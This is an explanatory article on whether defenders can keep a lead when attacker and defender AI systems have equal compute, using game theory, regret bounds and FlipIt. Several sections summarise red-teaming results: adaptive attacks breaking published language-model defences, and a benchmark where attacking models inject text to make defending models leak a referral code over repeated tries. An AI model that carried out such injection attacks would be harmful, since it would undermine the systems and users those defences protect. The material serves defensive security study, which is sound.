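# Can defenders keep a lead when attacker and defender AI systems have equal compute?

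## What does it mean to keep a lead with equal compute?

General-purpose AI models can search software for flaws, write programs that exploit them, and write repairs, so the same model can help either attackers or defenders. Security researchers, economists and military analysts have all asked which side gains more. Their answers differ, partly because they measure different things.

Suppose a hospital runs its appointments on one server. One team wants to steal the patient records on that server, and another team has to protect them. Both teams rent the same AI model, study the same program, and can spend up to $12,500 each. According to *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), an essay on the economics of AI hacking, one attempt cost that much when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Mythos on a simulated company network. The money paid for 100 million tokens,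 the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

The team that wants the records is the attacker, the side trying to cause a failure. The hospital's team is the defender, the side trying to prevent it. The failure may be a breach, a wrong output from an AI model, or a breakthrough on a battlefield.

Compute is the amount of calculation a side uses, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one step of arithmetic on two numbers. Training compute is used to make a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Run-time compute is used to run the finished model, including the reasoning it produces before it answers.

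A side can partly make up for a weaker model by running it longer. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending AI agents, counted how often each model used an outside tool while working through a set of hacking exercises. Most models stopped improving after about 50 uses, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new exercises past 800.

In the hospital case, both teams rent the same model, so training compute is the same for both and only run-time compute matters. If the defender instead trains its own model to resist attacks while the attacker only runs one, "equal compute" has to count both training and run-time compute.

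### Measuring the balance

The central term, "offense-defense balance", comes from military scholars. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it by comparing what each side must invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that other writers use it to mean the stability of relations between states, the extent of the damage, or the difficulty of an attack. For compute, the relevant meaning is how effective investment in attack is compared with investment in defense for a given kind of conflict, since the balance for stealing data may differ from the balance for seizing territory.

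Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turned this into mathematics. Let A be what the attacker spends, D what the defender spends, and S some measure of the attacker's success. Then

E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success the attacker can expect on average. Economists call F a contest success function. It takes two budgets and returns an expected result, for instance a 30% chance that the attacker gets the records. Its shape depends on the kind of conflict, and Garfinkel and Dafoe write one version for software flaws and another for ground invasions.

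Whether defenders keep a lead can depend heavily on the choice of S. It could be a yes-or-no result, the number of records stolen, or the hours an intruder spends inside. It also has to exclude defences that stop an attack by shutting down the service, such as a hospital unplugging its server and losing its appointments. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports this problem in contests where AI agents attacked and defended live machines under shared limits. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, the difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of initial access was not statistically significant.

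Given F, Garfinkel and Dafoe offer two ways to state the balance. One fixes the result and asks about the money. Choose a level of success s, find the smallest attacking budget that reaches it, and divide the defender's budget by that figure:

ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

If the hospital spends $12,500 and an attacker needs $2,500 for an even chance of getting in, the ratio is 5. A higher ratio means an easier attack.

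The other measure fixes the money and asks about the result. Let the defender spend r times as much as the attacker, and read off how well the attacker does:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

When compute is equal, r is one and this measure becomes F(D, D). Asking whether defenders can keep a lead then means asking how large F(D, D) is and how it changes as D grows.

Growth matters because the same ratio of attacker to defender spending can produce different outcomes at different scales. An older definition, by the international-relations scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, treated the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must invest $3 million to beat a defender who invests $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that $6 million would then have to be just enough to beat $2 million, which isn't guaranteed, and they give a border wall as a counterexample.

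Even when attacker and defender spend the same amount, who wins can depend on how much they each spend. Suppose a border is ten miles long, one unit of money builds one mile of wall, and nobody can get past the wall. With 5 units each, the defender can wall off only half the border, so the attacker gets through. With 10 units each, the defender can wall off all of it and keep the attacker out.

### A lead in success and a lead in time

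"Keeping a lead" can mean two things. A defender has a success lead if it keeps the attacker's success below a stated level when both use the same amount of compute. The defender has a time lead if it has a capability or fix in place before the attacker can use the matching attack.

A success lead means little without a stated level of attack success. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which measures the compute needed to make AI models resist attack, sets that level at 10%. It counts defence compute until the share of successful attacks first falls to 10% or less and stays there at the next check. The model's ordinary accuracy must also remain within 2 points of where it began, so a defence can't qualify by making the model useless.

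Whether 10% is good enough depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt on a network had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one break-in after ten attempts and a 99% chance after 44. Holding the attacker to 10% per attempt is therefore a much weaker standard than holding them to 10% over a whole campaign.

A defender can have a time lead without a success lead. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to makers of critical software, so that they could harden their products before others had a comparable model. Suppose one of those firms uses that time to fix 90 of the 100 serious flaws in a program. It has a time lead on those 90. But once attackers get a similar model and use as much compute as the firm did, they can look for the other ten, and finding one may be enough for their attack to succeed.

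Spam filtering can produce the reverse, where the defender has a success lead but is never early. Suppose spammers try a new wording every morning and the e-mail provider updates its filter every night, so the provider is always late. It still has a success lead if it set its limit at 1 message in 100, only 1 in 200 gets through over the month, and the spammers use as much compute as it does.

Faster repair after a break-in does not give a defender a time lead, because the repair comes after the attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) considers a defender that divides its money between finding flaws before anyone exploits them and repairing the damage afterwards. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making it any less likely. Such a defender gains a lot if S counts the hours an intruder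 spends inside, but nothing if S counts break-ins.

### Equal in what sense?

Unless labeled otherwise, "equal compute" means that both sides use the same total amount of compute over the same period. Two other readings are common enough to cause confusion.

Equal compute per target is much more favorable to the defender. If an attacker has 100 units of compute and a hospital group matches that at each of its 100 hospitals, the two sides are equal at any one hospital, but the group uses 10,000 units in all, 100 times the attacker's total.

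Equal compute per month limits the attacker more than equal compute per year, because a yearly budget can be saved and used in a single month. If each side has 120 units for the year, a defender who uses 10 a month may face an attacker who waits eleven months and uses all 120 in December. The defender's earlier work reduces this advantage, since January's repairs still hold in December unless someone has rewritten the software in between. Whether the defender keeps a lead therefore depends as much on how long earlier work stays useful as on the monthly budget.

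Whether attacker and defender have equal budgets also depends on which costs are counted. *Beyond Success Rate* drew two sets of budget curves for its defensive tests, one counting only the model's tokens and the other adding charges for tools such as web search. Two agents with equal token budgets can have quite different total costs once tool charges are included.

Even if both sides spend the same on compute, they may not have equal capabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish the resources a side puts into a conflict from its capabilities, and compute is a resource. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cyberattacks, separates the two by measuring how intensively each side uses AI and using a separate function to convert a budget into that intensity. Defenders may well get less intensity from the same budget. *Cybersecurity AI* lists arguments for an attacker's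 advantage, including that repairs cost more and take longer to install than attacks, and that defenders have to put reliability first, while attackers can retry after a failure.

### One hundred systems

A simple example shows how much the difference between total and per-target spending can matter. Suppose a defender has 100 systems to protect and 100 units of compute, and an attacker also has 100 units. A system falls if the attacker spends more on it than the defender does, and holds otherwise. The attacker's goal is to break into at least one system. Real contests are more complicated, but this rule keeps the arithmetic simple.

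Suppose every system runs its own software, so work on one doesn't help with the others. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it gives each system one unit of compute. The attacker puts all 100 of its units on a single system, 100 times what the defender has there, and gets in. Two units would have been enough, so the attacker could have taken 50 systems by putting two units on each.

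If all 100 systems instead run the same program, one fix protects every copy. All 100 of the defender's units then protect each system, so the attacker's 100 units are not enough to breach any of them.

| | Separate software | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget of each side | 100 | 100 |
| Defence behind each system | 1 | 100 |
| Attacker puts 100 units on one system | breaks in | fails |
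| Least the attacker needs for a break-in | 2 | 101 |
| Ratio-for-success | 50 | 0.99 |
| Systems exposed by one winning attack | 1 | 100 |

Total compute is equal in both columns, but the ease of attack differs by a factor of about fifty. Sharing also has a drawback, shown in the last row. An attacker who obtains the 101st unit can use the same flaw on every system.

Open-source code is the real case closest to the right-hand column. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that if the companies relying on an open-source library all pay for AI to search it, the library will probably end up safer than anything one company could afford to build alone. The essay acknowledges that a widely used library is also a more valuable target, so attackers spend more on it. For software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe go further and treat everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender.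 That is a fair way to count who finds the flaw, but a fix protects only the systems where someone installs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that results favouring defence at high spending assume that companies will invest. Leading technology firms do, but a small hospital may sit in the left-hand column whatever the rest of the world spends.

The same essay also claims, more bluntly, that a defender must use more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will use exploiting them. If so, a defender with equal compute has no lead. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from the AI Security Institute's finding that models kept making progress as their token budgets rose, up to the largest budget tested. Those tests varied the attacker's token budget, so they show how F responds to A but not what the defence could have achieved with the same tokens.

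### Two opposed claims

Some argue that the side that adapts last wins, because it can study the other side's finished work and use all its compute on whatever that work missed. Others argue that enough compute on both sides eventually favours the defender, because a system has a limited number of places where an attack can succeed, and a defender with enough compute covers nearly all of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models support the case for defence, although in them growing budgets help the attacker first. But Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks grows forever, a defender can eventually cover each attack and still always have some attack uncovered.

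The familiar rules of thumb don't settle the question either, because they favor opposite sides. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that an attacker needs only one critical flaw, while a defender who wants a guarantee must find and patch them all. It adds that most attacks take several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker.

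In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. They expect the answer to depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. Their evidence stops before December 2025, about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

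## Does the side that moves second have the advantage?

The claim that the side that adapts last wins is about the order of play. Suppose the defender picks a defence d and the attacker picks an attack a, each from the options its budget allows, and let L(d, a) be the attacker's success when a is used against d. Both budgets stay fixed, so only the order changes.

If the defender goes first, the attacker sees d and picks whichever attack does best against it. A defender who expects this picks the defence with the least bad worst case. The attacker's success is then the minimum over defences of the maximum over attacks. If the attacker has to go first, its success is the maximum over attacks of the minimum over defences. The first number is never smaller than the second:

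min_d max_a L(d, a) ≥ max_a min_d L(d, a)

The proof takes two steps. Take any defence d₁ and any attack a₁. The best attack against d₁ does at least as well as a₁ does against it. And a₁ does at least as well against d₁ as it does against the defence that suits it worst. So

max_a L(d₁, a) ≥ L(d₁, a₁) ≥ min_d L(d, a₁)

This holds for every pair, including the defence that makes the left end smallest and the attack that makes the right end largest. So moving second never hurts the attacker, and for the same reason it never hurts the defender.

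Moving second doesn't always help. If some defence stops every attack the attacker could make, both numbers are zero and the attacker gains nothing by seeing the defence first. Software makers aim for this when they remove a whole class of flaw. The inequality also assumes that the second mover finds the best reply, which takes compute. An attacker who can study a defence but has enough compute for only a few attempts at it may do much worse than the maximum.

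### Two doors and one guard

Suppose the hospital keeps its paper records in a room with two doors and has one guard. The attacker tries one door per night and gets in if the guard is at the other. The table shows 1 for a break-in and 0 for a failure.

| | Attacker tries left door | Attacker tries right door |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at left door | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at right door | 1 | 0 |

The attacker always gets in if it moves second and can see where the guard stands, but never gets in if it moves first and the guard can see its choice. Switching the order of play changes the attacker's probability of success from 1 to 0 without changing either side's resources.

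If the guard chooses which door to guard each night by tossing a fair coin out of the attacker's sight, the attacker has a one-half chance of getting in, whichever door they try. Knowing that the guard uses a coin doesn't help the attacker unless they also know how it landed that night.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar is true of a large class of games. Game theorists call a single definite move a pure strategy, and a set of odds for choosing among moves a mixed strategy. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, suppose that two players each have a finite list of moves and may randomise over it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that the two sides of the inequality are then equal:

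min_p max_q L(p, q) = max_q min_p L(p, q)

Here p is the defender's set of odds, q is the attacker's, and L is now the attacker's average success. The common number is the value of the game, which is one half in the two-door game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that, as a result, committing in advance to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts a player in a two-player zero-sum game, even if the opponent knows the odds.

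The best odds can be uneven. If there are 3,000 records behind the left door and 1,000 behind the right, a guard who always stands on the left loses 1,000 records a night to an attacker who knows it. A guard who stands on the left with probability 3/4 each night loses 750 on average whichever door the attacker tries, because a quarter of 3,000 and three quarters of 1,000 are both 750. An attacker who had to announce its odds first could also secure an average of 750, by trying the left door with probability 1/4.

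Randomising doesn't make up for a shortage of guards. With 100 doors and one guard, an attacker who sees where the guard is always gets in, and one facing a guard placed at random still gets in 99% of the time. The order of play hardly matters here, because the defender almost always loses either way. So we can't conclude from the minimax theorem that a defender with equal compute has a success lead. Whether it does depends on the value of the game, and so on what each side can do with its compute.

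### What a random defence needs

A defender who chooses a move at random has to keep the result secret until the attacker has committed. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a set of odds from using odds to choose which move to commit to. In the second case, the opponent sees the chosen move before replying, so the randomness is useless. A hospital has this problem if it picks one security configuration at random and then runs it for a year while intruders can probe it.

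Attackers can also infer a defender's secrets from patterns in its behaviour. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) tests this on power-grid defences that keep changing the grid's settings so that false sensor readings stand out. The simulated attacker trained a model on past measurements and used it to forge readings. The more measurements it had, the fewer forgeries the grid's error check caught. Detection fell fastest when the defender chose each change by weighing costs against benefits, presumably because such a rule keeps returning to similar settings. When the changes were more varied, the attacker could reuse less of what it had learned.

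A defender can go further and feed the attacker false information. In the model in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the attacker's advantage includes a binomial coefficient, which counts combinations. Extra defensive capacity alone can't adequately offset this term. But a defender who misleads the attacker can anticipate the attack and concentrate on stopping it, which removes the term. Moving second helps only if the second mover's information is accurate. The theorem doesn't establish how often real attackers would be fooled.

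The other requirement is a known list of moves. The guard's coin flip works because the two doors are the only ways in. If the room also has a window that only the attacker knows about, the attacker gets in every time. A zero-day, a software flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't, is like that window. Von Neumann's theorem also assumes that the list is finite, and some games with infinitely many moves have no value, even when both players randomise.

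### Have randomised classifiers delivered it?

Researchers have tried using randomness to defend image classifiers, models that give each picture a label such as "truck" or "frog". The attacker changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the model give the wrong label. If a published classifier always treats the same picture the same way, the attacker can work out in advance how it will respond to a change.

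The theory is encouraging. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) model the контest between classifier and attacker as a zero-sum game with infinitely many moves. They prove that if neither side randomises and the attacker faces even a small penalty for altering pictures, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. They also prove that for any single classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) showed that the advantage of moving second disappears in this game too if both sides randomise.

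The experiments have gone less well. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture that labelled 55% of pictures correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Adversarial training, which means training a single model on attacks so that it resists them, reached 42%. Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that random mixtures were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models to an attack designed for mixtures. The usual test attack had been too weak against mixtures, which accounted for at least some of the reported gain.

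This doesn't contradict the theory, because a good mixture can exist without anyone having found it. According to *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024), randomising beats the best single option when several options are equally good in the worst case and no single input defeats them all. The guard's two positions meet this condition, since no door is open in both. A mixture of classifiers doesn't meet it if the same altered picture fools every member, because then it doesn't matter which one is drawn.

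Randomizing a classifier also helps an attacker who can try repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who keeps submitting the same altered picture. If a random classifier gets that picture right with probability p each time, it gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N. The attacker's chance of at least one success therefore grows with every try, as it does with repeated attempts on a network. Resubmitting the picture to a fixed classifier achieves nothing, because the classifier gives the same answer every time.

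Lucas and colleagues also took three published random defences and made them deterministic by reusing the same random noise for every picture. Two were about as robust as before. The third, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an image-generating model, fell from 88% accuracy under attack to 67%. It recovered to 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and matched the original with three. Randomness therefore provided some of the third defence's protection, but most came from the cleaning. In the other two, the protection came from averaging over several noisy copies or from a similar clean-up step.

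*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that random decisions can be harder for people to game than fixed ones, but warns that existing regulations may restrict their use in some areas.

Randomised classifiers have therefore not removed the attacker's advantage from moving second, although the minimax theorem seems to imply that they could. The theorem still holds, but to benefit from it a defender has to find good classifiers that fail on different inputs, and prevent an attacker who can keep trying from learning which one was picked.

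### When it pays to move first

So far we have assumed that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. But the two sides often value targets differently, and then a defender can do better by moving first and in public. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker picks one target to strike. In one example, there are three targets and one guard. The attacker only wants to find the target unguarded. The defender wants to catch the attacker and values some catches more than others.

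| Payoffs | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if the struck target has a guard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defender, if it has none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if the struck target has a guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if it has none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that the attacker can't observe how likely the guard is to be at each target. In equilibrium the guard spends a third of the time at each target, and the attacker strikes targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The attacker favours target 1 because otherwise the defender would move the guard toward the targets where a catch is worth more. The defender's average payoff is 6/11, or about 0.55.

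Now suppose the defender publicly commits to guarding target 1 with 34% probability, target 2 with 34% and target 3 with 32%. The attacker sees that target 3 is slightly less protected and strikes there. The defender catches the attacker 32% of the time, and each catch is worth 3, so the defender averages 0.96. It can get as close to 1 as it likes by moving each probability closer to a third.

The guard has hardly changed its routine, but the defender's payoff rises because the published odds steer the attacker to the place where a catch is worth most. The attacker's success rate also rises slightly, from 67% to 68%, so committing does not improve the defender's lead if the measure is the number of break-ins. Committing helps only on a measure that counts some outcomes as worse for the defender than others. Such a measure is often more realistic, since a hospital, for example, would much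 rather lose its canteen menus than its patient files.

The gain from committing can be much larger when the defender can't place guards freely. In another of the examples, a single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in 3 or 4. If the attacker strikes target 1, the defender scores 10 with the patrol there and 9 without it. If the attacker strikes target 2, the defender scores −2 with the patrol there and −3 without it. Without commitment, the defender always sends the patrol to 1 and 2, so the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender scores −2. If the defender publicly commits to spending half its time at targets 3 and 4, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender scores 9.5 on average. A defender who hadn't committed would be tempted to stop patrolling 3 and 4, because guarding targets nobody wants to attack looks like a waste.

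Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a system built on this model, called ARMOR, to schedule dog patrols and checkpoints on the roads to the terminals. ARMOR assumes that attackers watch the airport before they act, but some may not. Korzhyk and colleagues found that in games like the airport's, the police don't need to know which sort of attacker they face, because the best schedule to commit to in public is also an equilibrium schedule against an attacker who hasn't watched.

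The airport result depends on the attacker striking one target at a time. When Korzhyk and colleagues let the attacker strike several at once, the two schedules differed in a relatively large number of games. The result is therefore less useful to defenders of computer networks, where an intruder can try many machines at once.

### What happens when the defence can't reply

Evidence from language models seems to favour the side that moves second. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, many with near-perfect reported results. Once attackers adapted, most of the defences failed in over 90% of cases. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had found the same pattern earlier in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They got past 13 defences against altered inputs, even though the designers had tried to test those defences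 against adaptive attacks.

The reported and later results roughly match the two orders of play. When the designers of a defence test it on existing attacks, the defender in effect moves second. When someone designs a new attack for that defence, the attacker moves second. Attack success was near zero in the first case and over 90% in the second, which is close to the 0 and 1 of the two-door game.

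The attackers' 90% success rate doesn't measure how often they would win with equal compute. The 12 defences were frozen, and nobody gave their designers the successful attacks and a budget to respond. The two sides' compute wasn't matched either. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, and they left attacks that use less compute to later research. Assuming a strong attacker is a sensible way to test a security claim. They don't regard a defence as secure in the strict sense used in cryptography if a cluster of graphics chips can overcome it in 24 hours. In an equal contest, the defender could also use such a cluster for 24 hours.

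Because compute wasn't matched, it is also hard to say how much of the jump came from the order of play. The earlier tests often used old attacks that required little compute, so the later attackers both knew more about the defence and had more compute to use against it. The result is strong evidence that moving second helps an attacker with plenty of compute, but it doesn't measure F(D, D), the attacker's success when both sides use the same amount.

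A language model moves second in each exchange, since it reads the attacker's prompt before it answers. *MAGIC* (2026) models safety training as a game with this order. At the game's equilibrium, every answer the defending model might give to a prompt is safe, whereas an earlier analysis with simultaneous moves guaranteed safety only on average. But the model's developers move first, because a frozen model answers by a rule they fixed during training, and an attacker can study that rule by sending the model prompts. In the inequality, d is this whole rule, not a single answer. The developers move again only when they retrain the model or change the software around it, and how much the attacker can do in the meantime depends on how long that takes.

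## How does the time each side has to adapt change the outcome?

A frozen defence works until attackers find a way past it, and then fails until its developers replace it. Let a now stand for the number of days a new defence lasts before attackers break it, and d for the number of days the developers then take to put a working replacement in place. Each number is one side's adaptation cycle, the time it needs to notice a change by the other side, find an answer and put it into use. If the pattern keeps repeating,

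share of time exposed = d / (a + d)

With invented numbers, say attackers get past each version of the hospital's e-mail filter after 2 days, and the hospital then takes 14 days to replace it. The filter fails for 14 of every 16 days, or 87.5% of the time.

If AI made everything ten times faster for both sides, a would fall to 0.2 days and d to 1.4 days, and the hospital would still be exposed 87.5% of the time. But some delays don't shrink with extra compute. The hospital may spend 7 of its 14 days running each new filter beside the old one to check that it doesn't block laboratory test results. In that case, only the other 7 days would shrink, to 0.7, so d would fall to 7.7 days and the exposed share would rise to about 97%.

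| | a (days) | d (days) | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 14 | 87.5% |
| All work ten times faster | 0.2 | 1.4 | 87.5% |
| The same, but the hospital still tests for 7 days | 0.2 | 7.7 | 97% |
| The same, but attackers also have a fixed delay of 1 day | 1.1 | 7.7 | 87.5% |

In the last row, attackers have to wait a day for someone to open their message, however quickly they write it. That delay is half of their original cycle, just as testing is half of the hospital's, so neither side gains on the other. Speeding up both sides equally hurts the side whose fixed delay is a larger share of its own cycle.

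In the third row, more compute would hardly help the hospital. Halving its search time again would leave it exposed 97% of the time, while cutting testing from a week to a day would lower the share to 89%. It could also keep a different, fully tested filter in reserve and switch to it within hours, but it would then need another tested filter ready before attackers broke that one.

### Retries and memory

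The number of tries an attacker gets depends on how quickly the defender reacts. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 tries works is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. At 100 tries a day, 500 tries take five days. A defender who notices and blocks the attacker after half a day allows only 50 tries, which lowers the attacker's chance to 39%, even though each try is still as likely to work.

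Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are rarely independent. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this with language models. The defending model had a task and a rule to follow, such as drafting replies to support tickets without revealing a referral code. The attacking model wrote part of the text the defender read, saw the response, and could try again up to 15 times. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 such tasks.

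On the first try, attackers succeeded in at most 1% of contests against any of the three defenders. By the fifteenth try, they had succeeded in 8% to 17% of contests, depending on the defender, and the rate was still rising.

Retries alone could produce a rise of about this size, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance of success each give a 14% chance of at least one success. But a separate test on three of the tasks suggests that learning also mattered. With the same number of tries, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none of 36.

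In the main test, only the attacker could learn from earlier rounds. The defenders had no memory and saw each attempt as a new conversation, as they would if an attacker opened a new session every time. When Jain and colleagues let defenders remember the earlier rounds, attack success on three tasks fell from 57% to 31%. A real defender would need to connect attempts across sessions to get the same benefit, which is hard if the attacker keeps changing accounts.

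Even a small change to a defence can undo some of the attacker's progress. One extra paragraph, telling the defender to prefer its main instructions when later text contradicted them, cut attack success on six tasks from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack in two of those tasks and made no difference in a third, where the defender had to protect a password.

Changing the model can help the defender more. Recorded attacks worked in 67% of replays against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of replays against the other two models. Much of what an attacker has learned may therefore stop working when the defender switches models. The benefit depends on which model the defender switches from and to. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

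### What a defender can learn from its losses

Online learning, the mathematics of repeated choice with feedback, offers a defender with memory a guarantee. The defender has a list of N defences and picks one in each of T rounds. Its loss in a round is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever single defence on the list would have done best against the same attacks. A standard method, exponential weights, keeps the expected regret per round low:

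average regret ≤ √(ln N / (2T))

With 1,000 defences, the limit is about 0.19 after 100 rounds and about 0.019 after 10,000.

The defender starts by giving every defence a weight of 1. In each round it picks a defence at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then works out which defences would have failed against that round's attack and multiplies their weights by e^(−η), where η sets how fast the defender learns. For 1,000 defences and 100 rounds, the best η is about 0.74, so a defence loses about half its weight each time it would have failed.

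The proof compares two limits on the sum of the weights. Let C be the defender's expected total loss and C* the total loss of the best defence. The sum can't be smaller than the best defence's own weight, e^(−ηC*). It also shrinks whenever the defender is likely to lose, and after T rounds it is at most N·e^(−ηC + η²T/8). Putting the two together gives

C − C* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and dividing by T then gives the limit above.

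The attacker can know all the weights and choose its attack accordingly. Only the result of the draw has to stay secret, as with the guard's coin toss. A longer list of defences also raises the limit only slightly. After 10,000 rounds, the limit is 0.019 with a thousand defences and 0.026 with a million.

A defender with low regret can still suffer many break-ins. If the best defence on the list fails in 60% of rounds, a defender with a regret of 0.019 fails in about 62%. An attack that beats every defence on the list, like the window in the records room, always succeeds, but the defender's regret is zero because no other choice would have helped.

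Average regret falls over time, but that also doesn't protect defenders from irreversible losses. The upper bound on total regret still grows, from about 19 extra failures after 100 rounds to about 186 after 10,000. An e-mail provider can tolerate 186 extra spam messages, but a hospital that loses its patient records in the first round can't recover them by making better choices later.

The method also requires data on how every defence would have done, including those not in use. A spam filter's developers can get this by running yesterday's messages through all their filters. A defender who sees only how its chosen defence did faces a limit of √(N/T), up to a constant factor. For 1,000 defences and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.3, compared with 0.019 for a defender who sees how all of them would have done. If nobody notices a break-in, the defender also counts that round as a success and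 keeps trusting the defence that failed.

### How often to reset a system

A defender who can't tell whether an intruder is inside can still clean the system periodically. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any moment, the attacker by breaking in and the defender by reinstalling the software. Neither knows who is in control until it moves, and each move carries a fixed penalty. A player's score is the fraction of time it controls the resource minus its move penalties per unit of time.

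The simplest case has both sides moving at regular intervals, with random starting times. If the hospital resets its server every 10 days and the attacker breaks in every 30 days, one in three of the hospital's intervals contains a break-in. On average it comes halfway through, so the attacker holds the server for half of that interval, or a sixth of the time overall. Whenever the defender moves at least as often as the attacker,

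attacker's share of time = attacker's rate / (2 × defender's rate)

Each side's rate of moves is its compute budget divided by the compute a move takes, so equal budgets cancel out when the two rates are compared. The attacker then holds the server for a share of the time equal to the compute needed for a reset divided by twice the compute needed for a break-in, provided that a reset takes no more compute than a break-in. If the two take the same amount, each side holds the server half the time. If a reset takes a tenth as much as a break-in, the attacker holds it 5% of the time. Doubling both budgets doesn't change these shares, because both sides move twice as often.

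A defender can also reset so often that attacking stops being worthwhile. Suppose a break-in is worth the effort only if it gives the attacker more than 10 days of control. If the hospital resets the server more often than every 20 days, an attacker who can't predict the resets holds it for less than 10 days per break-in on average, and does better by giving up. Van Dijk and colleagues note that this is worthwhile for the defender only if its own moves take much less effort than the attacker's.

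Regular resets work badly against an attacker who can find out when the last one happened, because the attacker can break in immediately after each reset. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues show that the hospital would have to reset more often than every 10 days to drive this attacker out. If it resets less often, it should randomise the intervals. For the same reason, they recommend resetting passwords at random times rather than on the common 90-day schedule. They also recommend running services on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes.

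FlipIt makes frequent resets look more effective than they are, for two reasons. Every break-in in the game requires the attacker's full effort, but when a reset reinstalls the same flawed program, a real attacker can reuse the same method with almost no effort. The score also counts only time in control, but an attacker who copies every record in an hour doesn't need to stay.

The mathematics is also incomplete for the most relevant case, where both sides learn as they play. Van Dijk and colleagues restrict their analysis to defenders who don't react to what they observe, and call the game with two adaptive players the most challenging. *QFlip* (2019) added a player that learns by trial and error, but tested it only against opponents that drew the intervals between their moves from fixed distributions.

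### Nine rounds of Go

Researchers have run contests with repeated adaptation in Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source Go program, normally plays far better than any person. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs can defeat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo fails to detect. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

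KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo resisted the original attacker, but a new attacker, trained with 9% as much compute as KataGo, beat it in 75% of games when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move and in 56% when it took 65,536. Replacing KataGo's network with a different design, a vision transformer, didn't remove the weakness either, as an adapted attacker won 78% of games.

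The remaining defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest attacker until the defender's win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. But the final attacker, using only 600 search steps per move, beat it in 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps and 42% when it used 65,536.

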